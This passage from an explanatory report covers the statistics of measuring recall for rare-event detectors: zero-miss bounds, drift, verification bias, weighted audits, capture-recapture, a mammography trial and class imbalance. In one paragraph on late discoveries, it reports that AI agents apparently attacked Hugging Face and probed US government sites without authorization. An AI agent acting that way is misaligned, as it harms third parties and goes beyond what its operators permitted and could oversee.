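Collecting more events from the same ten incidents would hardly help. Even a thousand events from each would be equivalent to just under 20 independent events. A test on 300 independent events without a miss supports a recall above 99%, but a test on 19 supports only about 85%. If the detector catches or misses each incident as a whole, the test has only ten independent events, and catching all ten supports a recall of 74%.

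The correlation is hard to measure. Ten incidents give a poor estimate, and a test without misses gives no estimate, because every event has the same outcome. A cautious tester will therefore count incidents and report that number beside the number of events. In some uses the incident is the right unit anyway. Security staff may need only one alarm per intrusion to find its other sessions, so recall over intrusions matters more to them than recall over sessions.

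### Updates and drift

In the running example, if developers update the model every 90 days, about 90 events occur between updates. If the model catches 81 of them, the exact interval for its recall is 82% to 95%. If it catches all 90, the zero-miss rule gives a lower bound of 96.7% on recall. The 299-event test would take more than three update periods, so no version stays in use long enough to pass it.

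Adding up events across versions is sound only if the updates leave recall unchanged, which is usually what the tester wants to find out. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem about bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one. The owner needs a long period in which the fix causes no failure before trusting the repaired program as much as the old one. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on many more inputs than a typical bug fix does, so the objection seems to apply at least as strongly to retraining.

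Developers can keep old events and run each new version on them. With 299 stored events, they can fully test a new model on its first day. This is the best available remedy, but it becomes less reliable with repeated use. Developers who keep choosing between versions by their results on the same 299 events will gradually favor versions that do well on those events, and the measured recall will be higher than their true recall. The stored events also become outdated as hospitals buy new scanners, fraudsters change their methods, and attackers write new tools. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability is specific to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

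An operator can see some of this drift without knowing which cases are events. Software can track the distribution of scores, the number of alarms, and properties of the incoming cases, such as the brightness of scans or the size of payments. These figures respond quickly to changes in the negatives. If the invented detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, daily alarms would rise from about 101 to 151, and staff would notice at once.

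A fall in recall barely changes the same figures. If recall halved from 90% to 45%, the detector would raise on average 0.45 fewer alarms a day, out of 101, while chance alone moves the daily total by about ten in either direction. Detecting the change from alarm counts would take more than ten years, even if nothing else changed. The distributions of inputs and scores are no more useful, because only one case in 100,000 is an event, and attacks that have come to resemble ordinary traffic make the data look more ordinary.

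Staff who review the alarms would have better evidence, because they would find about 14 real events a month instead of 27. But they would see the same drop if attacks became half as common. Telling the two explanations apart requires the true status of the unflagged cases, which usually arrives late. Even with that information for every case, it would take about 85 events to detect, with 80% power, a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of events caught. If the model is updated every 90 days, collecting that many events would take nearly the whole time between updates.

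### Driverless cars and failure-free miles

The best-known use of the zero-miss rule concerns self-driving cars, with miles in place of events and deaths in place of misses. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

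That is the minimum because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Showing with 80% power that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. More common outcomes take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the minimum for injuries, again assuming a perfect record, is only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that road testing alone couldn't establish safety before cars went on sale, and recommended adding other methods such as simulation.

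When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives industry estimates that all American autonomous vehicles had driven 44 million miles by around June 2023 and 145 million by May 2025. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, across five metropolitan areas.

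That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule would only put the fleet's death rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles, about the national human rate in 2013. The national rate is a crude benchmark for a service confined to certain cities, and Waymo advises against using it.

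For serious injuries and deaths taken together, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. The exact confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Three events are enough here because the difference is large. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles was for detecting a 20% improvement in a much rarer outcome.

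Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. At the human rate, about two such crashes would be expected over that distance, and the chance of seeing none would be about 15%, so the 100% figure is weak evidence by itself. San Francisco's 94% reduction is stronger evidence because it is based on about 32 expected crashes.

The company calculated all of these figures itself from crash reports that federal regulators require. An independent study by IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, supports their general direction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Overall crash involvement was 68% lower, though in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Analysts object that the cars drive only on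 urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers the whole question open. That seems too sceptical about serious crashes on the streets where Waymo operates, but reasonable about deaths and about other roads.

The fleet's record also mixes versions of the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) identified three versions in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 alone. The version now on the road has therefore driven only some of the 271.3 million miles.

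Waymo can collect more miles by putting more cars on the road, but a hospital or network operator can't choose to have more of the events its detector is meant to catch. It can speed up the test only by sharing data with others who face similar events.

### Ultra-high reliability and prior evidence

For some systems, no practical amount of testing is enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

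They then considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If its failure rate is constant and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce that to about 114 years, if each copy ran under conditions like those in real use.

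Finding and fixing faults doesn't overcome the limit either. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that show up often are found and fixed first, and the rest can be extremely rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises that showing ultra-high reliability by statistical testing is very difficult.

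Engineers know how they built a system and how similar systems have performed, and this evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in principle, and their full formula includes prior belief. But if a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and there is time to test it for only a thousand, the tester has to be practically convinced that it meets that requirement before the test begins.

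Earlier evidence helps more when the recall target is lower. If that evidence is equivalent to 200 events without a miss, the zero-miss rule for 99% recall requires only 99 more, and the test in the running example takes just over three months instead of ten.

The 200 is hard to justify. Past results count only if the new system is the same kind of system as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. A good record with earlier products is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such a record with a long failure-free test increases confidence, but not dramatically.

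A tester should give full credit for 200 catches by an earlier version of a detector only if the new version would do as well on the events arriving now. The tester also has to set the credit before seeing the new results, and can't count the same events again in the test. If the old catches get only half credit, the number of new events needed rises from 99 to 199. If a retrained model faces a new kind of attack, the old catches may deserve no credit, in which case the tester again needs all 299 new events.

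## Estimating recall when missed events go unrecorded

Recall is hard to measure even when every event is eventually discovered, and harder when misses go unrecorded. In most deployments, staff examine only the flagged cases, so they soon recognise false alarms but learn of misses only by accident. Over 100 days, the invented detector meets about 100 events, catches 90 and misses 10. If only one of the misses is discovered, the records contain 91 events and 90 catches. Recall calculated from those records is 98.9%, although the actual figure is 90%.

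Write r for the true recall and u for the share of misses that come to light. The records then show:

apparent recall = r / (r + u × (1 − r))

If only one in ten missed events is discovered, a detector that catches half of all events appears to catch 91% of them. If no missed events are discovered, any detector that has caught at least one event appears to have perfect recall.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias, because doctors mainly verify the true condition of patients who test positive. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels", which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) applies to outcomes that become available only after an earlier decision to look. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies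 of tests for coronary artery disease.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. Imaging looks abnormal in 100 of them, and biopsies of 75 of these find 50 cancers. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies gives a recall of 50/55, or 91%. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal images and 50 among the 400 with normal images, so the corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

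The correction assumes that doctors chose whom to biopsy from the imaging result alone, but they often know more than that. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* considers programs that predict acute coronary syndrome from a heart recording. If doctors order further tests for patients whose recording looks normal but who seem ill for other reasons, the tested patients will be sicker than untested patients with similar recordings. Scaling up from the tested patients would exaggerate the number of missed cases.

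### Job postings with high precision and low recall

A system with high precision can still have very low recall. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) audited the labels that a small language model gave to 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. The model judged from each posting's title and description whether the job was fully remote. It flagged 2,450 postings, and about 95% of the flags were correct according to the postings' text. People who validate such labels usually read a sample of the flagged records, and here that check would have found few errors. But employers had separately marked 4,787 of the jobs as remote, and the model missed 55% of those.

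The employers' marks are an imperfect standard. Of the flags that seemed wrong by that standard, 86% were on jobs that the posting described as remote. Of the postings the model missed, about half did not mention the working arrangement, so the model could not have identified them, and only about 27% said the job was remote. If we count only that 27% as misses and ignore remote jobs that neither the employer nor the model marked, recall was roughly three quarters.

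The model tended to catch jobs that announced remote work at the top of a short posting and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. Long postings were for better-paid jobs, so an analysis using the model's labels underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Adding the missed jobs eliminated this error, but removing the false positives did not. Many of the missed postings gave their location only as "United States", so a rule that flags such postings raised recall from 45% to 72%.

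Farahat found 73 misses with only 650 readings of flagged and unflagged postings, because 13% of the jobs were remote and the model missed many of them. The same kind of audit takes far more work when events are rare.

### Random checks of unflagged cases

The simplest audit is to draw a random sample of unflagged cases and determine which were events. Multiplying the share that were events by the total number of unflagged cases gives an estimate of the number of misses, without any assumption about how the detector works.

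The hypothetical detector leaves about 99,900 cases a day unflagged, including one missed event every ten days. Checking 1,000 of these cases a day would take about ten people working full-time at Erbacher's pace of twelve an hour. They would see about 1% of the unflagged cases and so find about 1% of the missed events, or about one every 1,000 days.

Finding no missed events is weak evidence of high recall. After 100 days and 100,000 checks without a miss, the zero-miss rule puts the share of events among unflagged cases below 3 in 100,000. That still allows three missed events a day, and since the detector catches 0.9 a day, its recall could be as low as 23%. Showing a recall of at least 80% would take about 1.3 million checks without a miss, or more than three and a half years. A detector with a true recall of 90% would have only about a one in four chance of completing those checks without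 a miss.

Random checks also assume that reviewers recognise an event when they see one. If they wrongly call one negative in 10,000 an event, they will report about a hundred false misses for every real one, and the estimated recall will drop to about 8%. A second, more careful look at each apparent miss removes most of these errors, but it does not recover events that the first reviewer overlooked. Reviewers should not see the detector's score, because it may influence them. Farahat hid the salaries from his readers for a similar reason. When people read postings with the salary visible, their judgements about remote work seemed to follow pay more closely, though the evidence was not conclusive.

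Published medical studies have estimated recall from very few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's hypothetical programme, corrected recall is 57% if five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal images have cancer, 77% if two do, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants, 122 of whom had the definitive examination. The study found no misses and reported a corrected recall of 100%, but a single miss would have reduced this to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies with 5,000 participants, of whom doctors verified 10%. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, about as much uncertainty as in a study of 100 patients who all have the definitive test.

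### Sampling by score

Staff can find misses faster by checking the unflagged cases most likely to be misses. If scores follow the normal curves assumed earlier for the invented detector, the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases of each day contain 81% of all misses. Staff who checked only those cases would find a miss about every 12 days, but would learn nothing about the other 98,900. If attackers started using a new tool once a day, and its sessions always scored near the bottom, true recall would fall to 45%, but the audit's estimate would still be about 92%.

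Weighted sampling avoids this by keeping some checks at every score level. Staff divide the unflagged cases into bands by score and check a random sample from each band. They then count each miss they find as one divided by the probability of checking it, so a miss from a band in which they check one case in 22 stands for 22 misses. This is importance sampling, and for the invented detector it might look like this:

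| Score band of unflagged cases | Cases a day | Checks a day | Weight of a miss | Misses found in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1,000 | 290 | 3.4 | 24 |
| Middle | 8,900 | 400 | 22 | 0.8 |
| Lowest | 90,000 | 310 | 290 | 0.003 |

The split follows a rule by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which makes the number of checks in each band proportional to the band's size times the spread of results within it. When misses are rare, that spread is roughly the square root of the share of misses in the band. With the same 1,000 checks a day, staff find about 25 misses in 1,000 days instead of one. The typical error in the estimated number of misses falls to about a third of its previous size, which would otherwise take ten times as many random checks.

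The lowest band receives nearly a third of the checks and almost never yields a miss. But a single miss there would add 290 to the estimated total of about 100 missed events, and the estimated recall over the 1,000 days would drop from 90% to about 70%. Such a miss could be the first sign of the new attack tool, which these checks would find about once in 290 days, though an operator may be tempted to discard it as a fluke.

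*PinSieve* (2026), on a system that sorts enterprise content by quality, uses weights of this kind. The system passes some items automatically and escalates others to reviewers, who also audit a sample of the passed items. Its estimate is:

miss rate = total weight of misses found among passed items / total weight of all events found

The developers clip extreme weights and report unweighted results as a secondary check. Clipping makes the estimate steadier, but it reduces the influence of misses among the items that reviewers seldom audit. With a cap of 100 in the example above, the miss from the lowest band would count as 100 misses instead of 290, and the estimated recall would rise from 70% to 82%.

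Even when the bands are well chosen, each needs enough checks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), on how security teams edit their detection rules, tests a program that recognises edits made to suppress false alarms. The hand-labelled sample began with 60 edits that the program had flagged and 60 that it had not, 15 from each of four groups. Recall is then estimated by scaling each group's miss rate up to the group's full size. If 15 checks find no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 18%, which in a large group could mean hundreds of misses.

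### Dividing the checks between alarms and unflagged cases

When staff cannot even check every alarm, they have to divide their time between alarms and unflagged cases. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out the best division for classifiers at Yahoo Mail, which sort messages into categories such as travel and invoices. Let k be the number of flagged messages for each unflagged one, p the precision, and q the share of events among unflagged messages. Then:

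recall = 1 / (1 + q / (k × p))

Checks of flagged messages measure p, and checks of unflagged messages measure q. A plain random sample contains k flagged messages for each unflagged one, and an over-sampling ratio of s raises that to k × s. The estimate of recall is most precise when:

s = (1/k) × √( [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] )

One Yahoo classifier had a k of 0.033, a precision of 86% and a recall of 56%, and about 2.2% of the messages it left unflagged should have been flagged. For this classifier, the formula gives an s of about 1.8. Raising s further improves the estimate of precision but slightly worsens the estimate of recall, because fewer checks remain for unflagged messages. Shang and colleagues calculated that Yahoo needed to check 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged messages to measure both within five percentage points, so even at the best ratio, 94% of the checks go to unflagged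 messages.

Checking about 4,600 messages is manageable, and that number is enough because roughly one unflagged message in 45 was a miss. For the invented detector, one unflagged case in a million is a miss, so reaching the same margin for recall would take about 12.4 million random checks of unflagged cases, even if staff had already examined every alarm. At 1,000 checks a day, the work would take about 34 years.

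Shang's formula and Neyman's rule both require a rough idea of how common the misses are and where they lie, which is largely what the audit is meant to find out. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) uses adaptive importance sampling, in which early checks guide later ones. Staff might start from the detector's scores, check a batch, and then sample more heavily from the regions where they found misses. They record the probability of each draw when they make it, so that the weights remain correct.

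If the first round of checks finds no misses among low-scoring cases by chance, even though some exist, the second round may skip those cases. Farahat guards against this with the zero-miss rule. When the first round finds no errors in a group, he plans the second round as if the group's error rate were three divided by the number of checks, so that some second-round checks still go to that group.

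### Two detectors and capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two detectors allow the same calculation, called capture–recapture. If the first catches a events, the second catches b, and m of these are the same events, then:

estimated total = a × b / m

estimated recall of the first detector = m / b

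Suppose that over 100 days the hypothetical detector catches 90 of 100 events. A second, weaker detector catches 60, including 54 of the 90 caught by the first. The estimated total is 90 × 60 / 54, or 100, and the estimated recall of the first detector is 54/60, or 90%. The exact 95% interval for that recall is about 79% to 96%. This estimate takes 100 days of data, whereas random checks would take many years.

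The calculation works only if the second detector is equally likely to catch the events the first one catches and the events it misses. Usually it is more likely to catch the events the first one catches, because detectors tend to miss some of the same events. If the second detector's 60 catches include 59 of the first detector's 90 and only one of its ten misses, the estimated recall is 98.3%, while the true recall is 90%. That estimate is nearly as wrong as the figure from the unverified records. If developers built the second detector to cover the first one's weaknesses, the estimate will be too low.

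Detectors that use different evidence are more likely to satisfy the assumption. An operator could compare a program that watches network traffic with one that reads logs on the computers, or a fraud model with customer complaints. A third detector helps show whether the other two overlap too much, but the estimate still omits events that none of them can detect. Staff also have to check the second detector's alarms, which doubles their work if its false-positive rate is the same as the first's. A random sample of all cases could serve as a second detector that is guaranteed to be independent, but it catches so few events that the operator would face the thousand-day wait again.

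### Estimating the total from scores or partial labels

A different approach estimates how many events there are without identifying the missed ones. The share of cases that raise an alarm is made up of true and false alarms, and anyone who knows the recall and the false-positive rate can solve for the prevalence:

prevalence = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, applied this formula to 4.9 million road-crash records from four American states to estimate how many collisions with animals the official coding leaves out. They also used a second method, which starts with a guess at the prevalence, adjusts each record's predicted probability to fit, takes the average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. When they tested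 both methods within a state, the average error was below 0.001. When they relabelled half of Colorado's known wildlife collisions as ordinary crashes, the second method put the hidden share at 1.89% of all records, compared with a true share of 1.91%.

The methods were not always accurate in a new state. After training on three states, they estimated Colorado's prevalence well, but they put Iowa's at between 1% and 3% when it was 14%, and Illinois's at almost zero when it was 5.3%. Estimation error is a bigger problem for rarer events. The second method's average error within a state, 0.0006, is tiny for crash records but 60 times the prevalence in the running example. In that example, one extra false alarm a day would more than double the estimated number of events.

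The formula also needs the recall as an input. If the invented detector's recall halved without anyone noticing, the formula would give half as many events, and the detector's owner would still believe that it caught 90% of them. The owner therefore can't use this method to audit the detector's recall, although Bello and colleagues could use their model to audit what police officers had recorded.

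Learning from positive and unlabelled data starts with some confirmed events and a large number of cases whose status nobody knows. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski (2026), in *PU classification under Non-SCAR*, set out the usual assumption, which is that every event has the same chance, c, of receiving a label, whatever its features. It follows that:

probability that a case is an event = probability that it has a label / c

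If c is 0.5 and 1% of a group of cases have a label, then 2% of the group are events. A developer can train a model to predict the labels and divide its output by c.

When the labels come from checked alarms, the assumption fails completely. Nearly every event above the alarm threshold gets a label and no event below it does, so a model trained on these labels learns to treat low-scoring events as negatives. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski also discuss a weaker assumption, that the chance of a label can vary with a case's features, as when very active customers leave more feedback. But correcting for this by dividing by that chance works only where the chance is above zero. Random checks meet this condition, and customer complaints might. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski could test their methods by hiding labels in data whose true classes they knew, but an operator doesn't know the true classes and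 so can't run the same test.

### MASAI and recall by follow-up

In some fields, researchers can eventually find missed events. A tumour that screening misses may later cause symptoms, and doctors can then compare the diagnosis with the earlier scan. The Swedish trial MASAI used such follow-up to compare two ways of reading mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and also marked suspicious areas for them.

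Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in the *Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
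|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning that the trial had to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. The upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin, so the trial demonstrated non-inferiority. It did not demonstrate a reduction, because the interval includes 1 (p = 0.41).

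News coverage of the trial often blurred this difference. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers, which is correct as a count (82 against 93). ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* went further, saying that the technology reduces the rate of diagnosis in the following years by 12%. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) also reported a 12% reduction. A gap of eleven cancers between two groups of about 53,000 women each could easily arise by chance.

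The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031. Sensitivity here means the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. Based on the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, consistent with Lund University's figure of 29% more. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 420 and 355. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have begun with similar numbers of cancers.

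Part of the difference of 65 cancers may be due to chance. The rest probably consists of cancers that were also present in the control group but went undetected and caused no symptoms within two years, including some that might never have caused symptoms. Follow-up doesn't count these as misses, so it overstates sensitivity. If the control group also had 420 cancers, its sensitivity was about 62%, not 73.8%.

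Follow-up can also make sensitivity look too low, because some interval cancers develop only after the screening, and no reader could have seen them. Doctors investigate a suspicious mammogram at once, but for everyone else they wait to see whether cancer appears. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the use of different standards for verified and unverified people as a source of bias in either direction. The comparison between MASAI's two groups is more reliable than either group's sensitivity alone, because both groups had the same follow-up.

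Follow-up is also slow. The last women joined in December 2022, and the two-year follow-up of all participants was complete by December 2025. A developer who updates a model every 90 days would release about a dozen versions in those three years.

### When an intervention erases the event

For some events, a successful response to an alarm removes the evidence that the alarm was right. If a hospital gives antibiotics to a patient whom a detector flags, and sepsis never develops, nobody can tell whether the treatment prevented it or the alarm was false. By contrast, when screening finds a cancer early, examining the tissue under a microscope can still confirm it.

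Suppose that 100 patients are on course to develop sepsis and the detector flags 90 of them. Treatment prevents sepsis in 60 of the 90, while the other 30 and the ten unflagged patients develop it. The records then contain 40 cases of sepsis, 30 of them flagged, so recorded recall is 75% instead of 90%. The 60 prevented cases are counted as additional false alarms. If better treatment prevents 85 cases instead of 60, recorded recall drops to 5/15, or 33%, although the detector is as good as before and more patients have benefited. This effect may partly cancel verification bias, which makes recall look too high, but nobody should count on that. A developer who retrains the detector on such records also trains it to classify the patients whom treatment saved as negatives.

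One remedy is to run the detector silently for a while before anyone acts on its alarms. Another is to withhold the response from a small random share of alarms. A bank might do this with small payments, but a hospital could hardly do it with suspected sepsis. Where possible, it is better to confirm alarms quickly, as when a bank holds a payment and phones the customer. Otherwise, a randomised trial can compare how many patients develop sepsis with and without the detector, though this measures the benefit of the whole system, not the detector's recall.

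### Late discoveries and legal duties

Some misses are recorded late. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. A recall figure for OpenAI's monitoring calculated on 19 July would have omitted this event. By 25 September, OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had probed US government sites during the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). The disclosure date does not show when the company first noticed the probing. A recall figure for a recent period should therefore state when the misses were last counted.

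The law requires some monitoring after deployment but rarely requires a search for missed events. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, but it does not prescribe random checks of unflagged cases or a minimum recall. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties were postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

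The United States has no general federal duty to monitor AI systems after deployment. Sector and state rules fill part of the gap, and many of their reporting deadlines also start when a company discovers the problem. Medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury after learning that their device may have contributed to it. California gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred.

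Federal rules on mammography come closer to an audit of recall. Clinics must follow up every positive mammogram, and when they learn that a woman they screened has since developed breast cancer, they must review her earlier images. The rules do not expressly require clinics to search for cancers that nobody has reported to them, so a clinic can comply without knowing how many it missed.

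## Training a detector from few examples

Developers train the next version of a detector on the events that the current one caught, plus the few misses that came to light. For the invented detector, a year of operation yields about 330 confirmed events and 36.5 million other cases. Such a dataset may have too few events for a model to learn what they look like. Separately, it may have so many negatives per event that the events barely affect the model during training. People call both problems "class imbalance", but many popular remedies help only with the second.

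### Too few events or too many negatives

Ten days of the hypothetical detector's data contain ten events among a million cases. Deleting all but ten of the negatives would balance the classes, but the model would still have only ten events to learn from. Fraud on Pix is hard to learn mainly because it is rare relative to legitimate payments, whereas the collection with 41 images of oil slicks mainly has too few examples.

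The ratio affects training through the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Most classifiers use the log loss. If p is the predicted probability of an event, then:

loss for an event = −ln(p)

loss for a negative = −ln(1 − p)

A case's score is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives it of being an event. At each training step, an event pushes its own score up with a strength of 1 − p, and a negative pushes its score down with a strength of p. Suppose the model starts by giving every case a probability of 50%. One day's roughly 100,000 negatives then push down with a combined strength of about 50,000, and the single event pushes up with 0.5, so the model quickly lowers all its scores. Once every case has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the negatives' combined strength and the event's strength are both about 1. From then on the two sides balance,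 and the model can learn which features distinguish events. The ratio of negatives to events therefore does little lasting harm to a simple model that trains on all the data at once.

The ratio is a bigger problem when training uses small batches, as it usually does for neural networks. With 128 cases in a batch, only about one batch in 780 would contain an event. The network would take hundreds of steps on negatives alone, then one step in which a single event changes its weights sharply.

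### Changing the ratio

Class weights multiply the loss for each event by a constant. A weight of 99,999 would make the two classes count equally in the invented detector's data. Random over-sampling has nearly the same effect, because it draws the same events repeatedly until they are as numerous as the negatives. Random under-sampling keeps every event and discards negatives at random. None of these methods adds new events to the training data.

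Under-sampling also throws information away, though less than one might expect. Suppose that a developer wants to estimate how much some feature, such as the size of a payment, differs on average between events and negatives. If the feature varies equally in both classes, the variance of the estimate is proportional to:

1 / number of events + 1 / number of negatives

With 330 events, keeping only 330 negatives doubles the variance compared with keeping them all, which is as bad as losing half the events. Keeping ten negatives per event adds only 10%. The developer could therefore keep ten per event, discarding 99.9% of the negatives, and train about a thousand times faster.

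SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new events from old ones. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, describe the steps. For each event, the program finds the nearest other events, usually five, by their distance in the space of features. It then picks points between the event and these neighbours:

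new event = event + u × (neighbour − event), with u a random number between 0 and 1

Interpolating between two events works well only if the cases between them are events too. The midpoint between two kinds of network attack may be harmless traffic. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), a test of rebalancing on ten clinical data sets, warns that SMOTE can produce impossible patients when it interpolates between categories or laboratory values.

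Focal loss gives less weight to cases that the model already gets right. If q is the probability that the model gives to the true class, then:

focal loss = −(1 − q)^γ × ln(q)

With γ = 2, the loss is multiplied by 0.0001 for a negative with a predicted event probability of 1%, and by 0.25 for a negative with a predicted probability of 50%. Millions of easy negatives then contribute almost nothing to the total loss, so training concentrates on the difficult cases.

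Logit adjustment adds the log-odds of the training prevalence to the model's score during training. For the invented detector, this constant is ln(1/99,999), or about −11.5. Because the constant accounts for the rarity of events, the model only has to learn how much each feature raises or lowers the odds. After training, the developer can drop the constant to treat the classes as equally common, or keep it to get probabilities that reflect the training prevalence. Subtracting the constant from the log-odds of a finished model leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so it is equivalent to lowering the threshold.

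Hard-negative mining looks for the negatives that a model confuses with events. The developer trains a first model on the events and a random sample of negatives, runs it on the remaining negatives, adds those with the highest scores to the training set, and trains again. The invented detector's staff supply about 100 hard negatives a day by checking false alarms. Adding unchecked high-scoring cases as negatives is riskier, because most of the missed events are among them. If the developer labelled each day's 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases as negatives for 100 days, it would mislabel about eight missed events and train the next model to miss similar ones.

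### Making up for missing events

A model can learn much of what it needs from other data. In pretraining, a developer trains a network on a large related collection, for example by having it fill in hidden parts of a million unlabelled scans. The network learns to summarise each scan as a list of useful features. The developer then trains a small final layer on the few labelled events and adjusts the rest of the network slightly or not at all. Ten or fifty events may be enough to set the small number of weights in that layer, though they are too few to set the millions in the whole network.

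How much pretraining helps depends on whether the first task taught the network features that matter for the second. In a small comparison, Andersen and colleagues predicted raised ketone levels in people with type 1 diabetes from 1,768 measurements, of which about 380 were raised. TabPFN, a network pretrained for tables of data, had an AUPRC of 0.51, compared with 0.46 for logistic regression. The two models differ in more than pretraining, so this is only mild evidence that pretraining helped.

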